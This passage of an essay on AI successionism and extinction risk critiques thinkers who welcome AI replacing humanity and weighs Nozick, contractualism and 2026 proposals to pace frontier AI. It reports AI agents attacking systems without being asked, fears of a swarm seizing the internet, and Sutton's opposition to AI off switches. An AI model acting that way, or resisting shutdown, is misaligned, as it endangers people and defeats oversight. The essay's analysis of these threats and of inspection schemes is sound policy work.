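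Land's argument does not depend on the machines being happier or kinder than people, so it offers no benefit to weigh against human extinction, which is its main weakness. People can accept that they are unimportant to the universe and still have good reasons to want to live.

Land later moved to Shanghai and became, with Curtis Yarvin, a leading figure in neoreaction. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, a series of essays from 2012, he discussed Yarvin's plan for a patchwork of states run as companies and sided with exit over voice. The patchwork most likely appealed to him because it would remove obstacles to the inhuman future he looks forward to. A majority in a large democracy could vote to slow AI down, and a world government could ban it. In a patchwork, a state that held back its machines to protect its people would lose money and talent to its neighbours. After enough competition, the remaining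 states would be those that developed technology fastest, whether or not they still needed people.

This is close to the process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, except that they regard it as a disaster. Land's position also shows how someone can support a plural order without valuing what attracts most pluralists to it. On this reading, Land values the patchwork only as a means, and the future he describes could do without the residents whom Yarvin's version needs as customers.

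### Effective accelerationism

Two anonymous Twitter users founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. One was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" built on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He concludes that people should help this process by developing AI as fast as possible, and writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

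Not all supporters of e/acc would welcome their own replacement. The investor Marc Andreessen names e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but *The no-human future* quotes his claim that the machinery of technology and capital "may be the most pro-human thing there is". He expects it to end poverty and other problems and to keep serving people. Unlike Verdon's followers, who could be indifferent to extinction, Andreessen's are betting that it will not happen.

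The argument from a cosmic drive assumes that what tends to happen is good. Even if intelligence has tended to increase, that does not make the increase good, just as a river's tendency to flood is no reason to pull down the flood walls. If the growth of intelligence were inevitable, nobody would need to help it along. Andreessen's version is easier to test, but it assumes that markets will keep serving people whose work is no longer needed, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

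Effective accelerationists like competition and dislike central control, so they are natural allies of people who want many small jurisdictions. Vox reports that Balaji Srinivasan, who proposed the network state, invests in Verdon's company, and that Andreessen favours start-up cities. But these ties don't mean the two groups have the same aim. A movement that wants faster technological progress will support self-government in a zone that lifts restrictions on AI, but has no reason to support it in Middle Town, whose farmers might vote to ban the machines. Effective accelerationism also treats pluralism as a means to an end, though for Andreessen that end is to benefit people.

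### The search for a worthy successor

In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on how to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so admirable that people would want it to replace them. Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Unlike Land, Faggella makes a moral case. He holds that only consciousness and the value that conscious beings can experience and create matter. He compares these to a flame, with humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any human can imagine, he thinks it would be wrong to insist on preserving humanity.

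Some well-known technologists hold similar views. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, compares AIs to children and says no parent would want a child to have an off switch. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that when a journalist asked him whether he could accept that AIs might wipe out humanity, he said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic, told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe such things, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

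The moral case is strongest for someone who wants as much value as possible and does not mind who enjoys it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machines have a 20 per cent chance of being conscious, and that if they are, their future would be ten times as valuable as a human one. The expected value of replacement is then twice that of human survival, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that all experience ends permanently. A successionist who reasons this way can accept a low chance that the machines are conscious if their potential future is valuable enough.

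Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* answers that anyone who says what makes a life valuable has to admit that some other being might have more of it. The commenter agrees that many forms of successionism are bad but thinks it is too early to rule them all out. Vox and the commenter can both be right. Conscious machines would have lives that mattered to them, so a future without humans need not be worthless, but this does not oblige people alive now to die to make room for it.

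### Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander, who devised the Archipelago, is willing to consider successors but asks much more of them. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he could accept a future in which AIs gradually settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or slowly die out, perhaps because people come to prefer robots to one another. These AIs have their own art, philosophy and political quarrels, and remember humans fondly. He could not accept a future in which a single AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

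He wants the successors to be conscious, and doubts that intelligence guarantees this. He also wants them to be many distinct individuals, since a great number of copies working together might be more like a hive than a nation. And he wants them to care about art, science and philosophy for their own sake, which an AI built to pursue one goal might not. He does not expect people to escape the problem by merging with AI. In chess, a grandmaster with a computer could beat a computer alone for about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, but now the human adds nothing.

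Even an AI that met these conditions should not take over by force. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and seize the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and probably conscious, but he expects that even Page would want to fight them off. A Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out his people was not a racist, and Alexander thinks that defending humanity's right to life, liberty and property is likewise not prejudice. His example is a problem for the expected-value argument, which implies that people should surrender to the fleet if the aliens enjoyed life enough.

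Alexander concludes that AIs fit to succeed us will not appear by default. People would have to learn how to give machines good values, which is the same work needed to make AI safe for humans. A successionist who accepts his conditions therefore has little reason to hurry, and no reason to accept a large risk from an AI whose character nobody understands.

Faggella's argument applies equally with or without pluralism, because one enormous mind could carry the flame as well as a million small ones. Alexander's conditions are compatible with pluralism. Many distinct machines could form their own communities, and his rule against force would protect any humans who preferred to remain as they were. The farmers of Middle Town could then refuse to step aside, as long as something still restrained machines far stronger than the farmers.

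## Whether one community may risk everyone's lives

Suppose the successionists win a fair election in Lower Town, which has always run its own affairs. The new council votes to build a superintelligent machine, and its own engineers estimate a 1 per cent chance that it will kill everyone on Earth. A pluralist who defends the right of Middle Town's farmers to close their shops on the day of rest has to explain why Lower Town cannot claim the same freedom.

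### The argument from exit

The explanation starts from the reason for letting communities differ in the first place:

1. In a pluralist order, each community may live by its own values, including values that its neighbours think mistaken.
2. The neighbours can accept this because they may stay out of the community, and its members may leave.
3. Nobody can stay out of a risk of human extinction, or leave one.
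4. The reason for tolerating a community's values therefore does not cover acts that impose such a risk on other people.
5. Other communities may stop these acts, unless the people in danger have agreed to them or there is some other good reason to allow them.

The conclusion needs more support than the rest. One reason for tolerating the machine no longer applies, but that alone does not justify force. If Lower Town painted its name on the Moon, nobody could move out of sight of the name, yet hardly anyone would go to war over it. Force seems justified against the machine because people have a right not to be killed. So the argument depends on whether exposing people to a small risk of death violates that right.

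Kukathas tolerates communities that are very hard to leave, so he would not make toleration depend on how easily people can leave. But his Federation keeps the peace between communities, so it could treat one community's risking everyone's lives as a kind of attack.

The argument also applies to the permanent world tyranny that Thiel fears, so it counts against any world authority that might become such a tyranny while enforcing a ban on the machine.

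### Believing in successors and building them

None of this justifies suppressing successionism, because the people of Lower Town put nobody else in danger until they start building a successor to humanity. They may preach and teach successionism, and leave their savings to a robot. They may even choose to have no children and let their own town die out.

A rule against building dangerous machines should be based on what a machine can do, regardless of its makers' beliefs. The same machine would be just as dangerous if its makers only wanted to cure cancer. Such a rule protects successionists from persecution for their beliefs and doesn't exempt people with kinder motives.

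Inspectors can still use developers' beliefs to decide whom to watch. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs a leading AI developer, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, and Musk was apparently using the word for humanity. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humans. The remark is too short to prove that he holds this view. But just as a bank looks harder at a borrower who would not mind going bankrupt, inspectors could reasonably look harder at a developer who would not regard human extinction as a failure.

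### Nozick on acts that might do harm

Nozick discusses acts that only might hurt someone in a chapter called "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", long before he turns to utopia. He needs a theory of such acts to answer anarchists. Reason's review of the book, also titled *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, explains that the hard cases are people who refuse to join a protective agency and whose own attempts at justice might violate somebody's rights. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), his answer is that private enforcement exposes everyone nearby to conflict or the fear of it, so the main agency may forbid it but then owes compensation.

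Nozick cannot say that every risk violates a right, because that would forbid almost everything people do. He considers a threshold, so that an act violates a right if the harm multiplied by its probability reaches a certain level. But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates a right, so the threshold could be no higher than a penny's worth of harm. If a life is worth a million dollars, a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone reaches that threshold, and driving a single mile in the United States carries roughly that much risk.

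He therefore compares three policies: banning a risky act, allowing it if whoever does it pays those who get hurt, and allowing it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk.

One of his reasons for banning some acts is fear. If anyone could break another person's arm as long as they paid for it afterwards, everybody would live in fear, including people whose arms were never broken and who would therefore receive nothing. Another reason is that payment without consent divides the gains unfairly. Suppose crossing Ruth's field is worth 100 coins to a man, and she would agree for anything above 10. In a bargain she might get 50. If he may cross first and compensate her later, he pays 10 and is 90 better off.

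But a ban on every risky act that lacks prior consent would make ordinary life impossible, since a driver cannot find and ask everyone who might be on the road. Nozick is more willing to accept payment in place of consent when asking people would take a lot of time or money and the act frightens nobody.

People who ban a risky activity may also owe compensation to those they restrict. In Nozick's example, others may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. But driving is an ordinary activity and very important in people's lives, so those who forbid it must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with his taxi fares.

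By these standards, the other towns may ban Lower Town's machine. It frightens people everywhere, and its builders know exactly whom they endanger. The other towns would owe the builders nothing for the ban itself, since risking everyone's lives is not an ordinary activity. But if the ban also closed a hospital that relied on safe AI, Lower Town could fairly ask for help replacing the hospital.

*Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz 1978) calls Nozick's solution for risky acts that involve no aggression radically mistaken. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) argues that his defence of the state fails at every step. The case against the machine requires only that people may protect themselves against a serious risk of death they have not agreed to, so it does not depend on his defence of the state.

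A ban on endangering everyone's lives would also fit Nozick's later view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes him writing in 2001 that a society may use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights. The ban would enforce only those rights, and each town could still decide for itself what makes a life good.

### Payment in advance

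Compensation normally follows the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so the builders would have to pay everyone before they switched the machine on. Insurance would not help, because the insurer and its customers would also be dead.

A 1 per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. At 1 million dollars per life, the payment would be 80 trillion dollars, or 10,000 dollars per person. That is about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. At the 10 million dollars per life that American officials use, the payment would be 800 trillion dollars, or nearly seven years of world output. A risk of one in 10,000 would cost a hundredth as much, so the builders would have a strong reason to make the machine safer first.

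However, some people would not accept any sum in exchange for a risk that their children and everyone else's would die. Officials base the value of a life partly on the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, which those people were free to turn down. If only one person in a thousand refused the payment, the builders would endanger 8 million people against their will. More than two billion others are children, too young to give valid consent. If the builders could go ahead just by paying 10,000 dollars per person, they would also keep all the gains above that amount, like the man who crossed Ruth's field.

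### What each person could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and Scanlon does not add different people's objections together, so a million people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that we should consider each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Suppose a disease kills one child in 100, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in 100,000. Vaccinating a million children will kill about ten of them, but it greatly improves every child's chance of surviving, so Frick would say that none of them has reason to reject it. His critics think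 the ten who die still have a complaint, even though the vaccine improved their chances.

Even Frick's approach leaves some people with an objection to the machine. Someone with 40 years left to live loses 1 per cent of them in expectation, or about five months. A patient in Lower Town might accept this, because the machine could add decades to their life. A farmer in Middle Town whose religion forbids the machine's medicines would lose the five months and gain nothing. If everybody wanted the same benefits, the builders might be able to justify the risk to each person. But the more people's ways of life differ, the more of them will bear the risk for benefits they don't want.

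Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argues that people who never come into existence cannot object to anything, and that the loss of civilisation does not by itself wrong any particular person. In her view, extinction is wrong because of what it does to people already alive, who might die early or in pain, or suffer from knowing that the end was coming. Nobody would have a complaint if everyone freely chose to have no children.

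Her account suits pluralists because the three towns can accept it without agreeing on what the future is for. It also gives pluralists a reply to successionists, since better lives for machines would not make up for killing people who never agreed to die. People who think the loss of future generations is the worst thing about extinction will find her account much too weak.

### A veto for every community

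Almost anything a large society does might carry some tiny risk to everyone. A laboratory that studies bird flu does, and a new power station might too, if its electricity ends up running a dangerous computer. Amodei (2026) makes the general point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people "can never reduce risks to precisely zero".

If every community could veto every such risk, very little would happen. Suppose 100 communities decide independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a given project. Only about 13 per cent of projects would go ahead, and with 1,000 communities practically none would. A community could also demand money for withdrawing a veto it never seriously meant.

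A majority vote would avoid the deadlock, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. But 51 per cent of voters cannot consent on behalf of the other 49 per cent, who would still be unable to leave after losing the vote.

It would be better for the communities to vote on a limit to the risk before anyone knows which projects it will block. For example, they might accept a total risk of one in 10,000 a year from all dangerous projects combined. If there were 100 projects, each could have a risk of one in a million a year. The same limit would apply to everyone, and nobody could veto a project that stayed within it. Some people would still object to any limit above zero, but they also impose small risks on others, so they could hardly live under a limit of zero.

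For AI, nobody can measure risks that small. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. If people who follow the subject closely disagree this much, a numerical limit mostly moves the dispute to who should estimate the risk, and that should at least not be the person building the AI.

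### Lives lost by waiting

Refusing a technology can also kill people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Middle Town blocks the machine, a dying patient in Lower Town cannot escape the ban, just as the farmers could not have escaped the machine.

A ban on the machine would stop Lower Town's engineers from saving their own patients, and stopping a rescuer is normally a serious wrong. Supporters of a ban often reply that failing to save someone is not as bad as killing them, but that doesn't address the wrong of stopping a rescuer. Still, people may stop a lifeguard from steering a boat through a crowd of swimmers to reach one who is drowning. They should then let the lifeguard go around the crowd, and a ban on the machine should likewise leave room for safer ways to find the same cures.

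On these numbers, a short delay is worthwhile if it greatly reduces the risk. A 1 per cent risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the world has from all causes in 15 months. Even if the machine would end all death on its first day, a delay of less than 15 months would save lives if it removed the whole risk. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, it would have to be shorter than about seven weeks. Like Bostrom's, these figures include only people alive now. They also treat a death that the machine causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent.

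### The proposals of 2026 to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most capable AI systems. They did not ask for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the blogger Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argued that no company or country could slow development alone.

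In September, Amodei said that AI was advancing drastically faster because it had begun to help build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

His November plan would require AI companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. No one could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei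 wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, and says that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone. He thus combines two of the policies that Nozick compared, banning some acts and requiring payment for damage from others.

His own company has so far adopted a weaker version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days, though it may extend this, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. He expects the training delay to postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

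Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to build or use AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere in the world, according to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

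The Sanders–Casar ban would do most to protect people who have not agreed to the risk, but it would be permanent. If researchers made such a machine as safe as a power station, the ban would still apply, and the farmers' right not to be endangered could no longer justify it. The ban would also cover any AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks, even if it is harmless. Amodei's plan could adjust to new evidence, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

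### Torres and the missing consent

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) bluntly accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Torres also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that if he were not involved in building AI, he would ask, with an obscenity, why the people building it "get to decide what happens to me".

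Amodei agrees that society "must have a say" in how people use AI and hopes that a slower pace will leave time for public debate. But having a say is less than giving consent, and Anthropic continues its research during that debate. Torres's complaint is a fair one to make against every company that builds systems its own leaders think might kill everyone, though it is less clear how a company could meet it. If consent requires everyone on Earth to agree, nobody will ever have it, and most people have not consented to nuclear deterrence or research on dangerous viruses either. A vote on a common limit would be an imperfect substitute, but it would give Middle Town a say, which it lacks when one company's board decides.

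In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies can restrain themselves at all, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks listen to those supervisors because the state can impose serious penalties. The November plan would partly meet this objection if Congress passed it, because the government could then block models.

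### Trust between rivals

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that rivals could slow down together without a single world power to force them. They compare the AI race to Rousseau's parable of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only for fear that the others will.

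Suppose a company gains 10 if all the companies slow down, 4 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while another races. With two companies, each should slow down if it is more than 40 per cent sure that the other will too. With ten, each must be more than 40 per cent sure that all nine others will slow down, which means being just over 90 per cent sure of each one. Inspectors can provide that assurance, but Landemore and Tang think a company's rivals, and especially foreign governments, will not believe evaluators the company brings in and who judge it by its own standards. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

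Trust solves the problem only if everyone prefers the stag. A company that expected to gain 12 by racing while the others waited would race even if it fully trusted them to wait. A successionist might race too, since they could welcome an outcome that the others regard as ruin. The rule therefore needs a way to stop people who do not want to cooperate.

### Enforcement without a singleton

One government can already stop some developers, both within and beyond its borders. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the United States government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. A clinic in Lower Town that relied on one of them had no vote on the shutdown. By October the Trump administration was in effect licensing new models under an unpublished framework. *The Many Open Questions*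 (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. So if the communities never agree on a shared rule, they may live under one that a single government sets and does not publish.

A shared authority would be less dangerous if its mandate were narrow. It could publish one limit on the risk of killing everyone, inspect the few places where people might exceed it, and have no say over beliefs, schools or taxes. The mandate could stay narrow only while dangerous AI needed a large data centre.

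The communities could also appoint several inspectors who answer to rival powers, for example one each for the United States and China and a third for a citizens' assembly. Suppose each inspector misses 20 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe ones, and that they make their mistakes independently:

| Who can stop a project | Safe projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed |
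|---|---|---|
| A single inspector | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 10% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 49% |

Failing to stop a project that would kill everyone is far worse than delaying a safe one, so any inspector should be able to stop a project. But a hostile inspector could then block all of a rival's projects. One compromise would let any inspector stop a project for 90 days but require a second to agree to extend the ban. An inspector who alone had noticed a real danger would then have 90 days to convince one of the other two. The inspectors would also need to use different methods for their mistakes to be independent.

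Expiry dates would keep the authority from lasting just because nobody could abolish it. But if all its powers expired on the same day, a small group of states could threaten to let the whole system lapse. The communities could avoid this by giving three inspection bodies staggered three-year terms, with one up for renewal each year. If one renewal were blocked, the other two bodies would still be in office, and any body that began to abuse its powers would need renewal within three years.

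The inspectors would have no army. If they found a violation, the member states would cut off the offender's supply of chips, equipment and trade. Since the authority could not tax its members, disarm them or stop them from leaving, it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But these limits would also let a powerful state defy it. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. If either country shut the inspectors out, the others could refuse to trade with it, but they could not send soldiers without risking a nuclear war.
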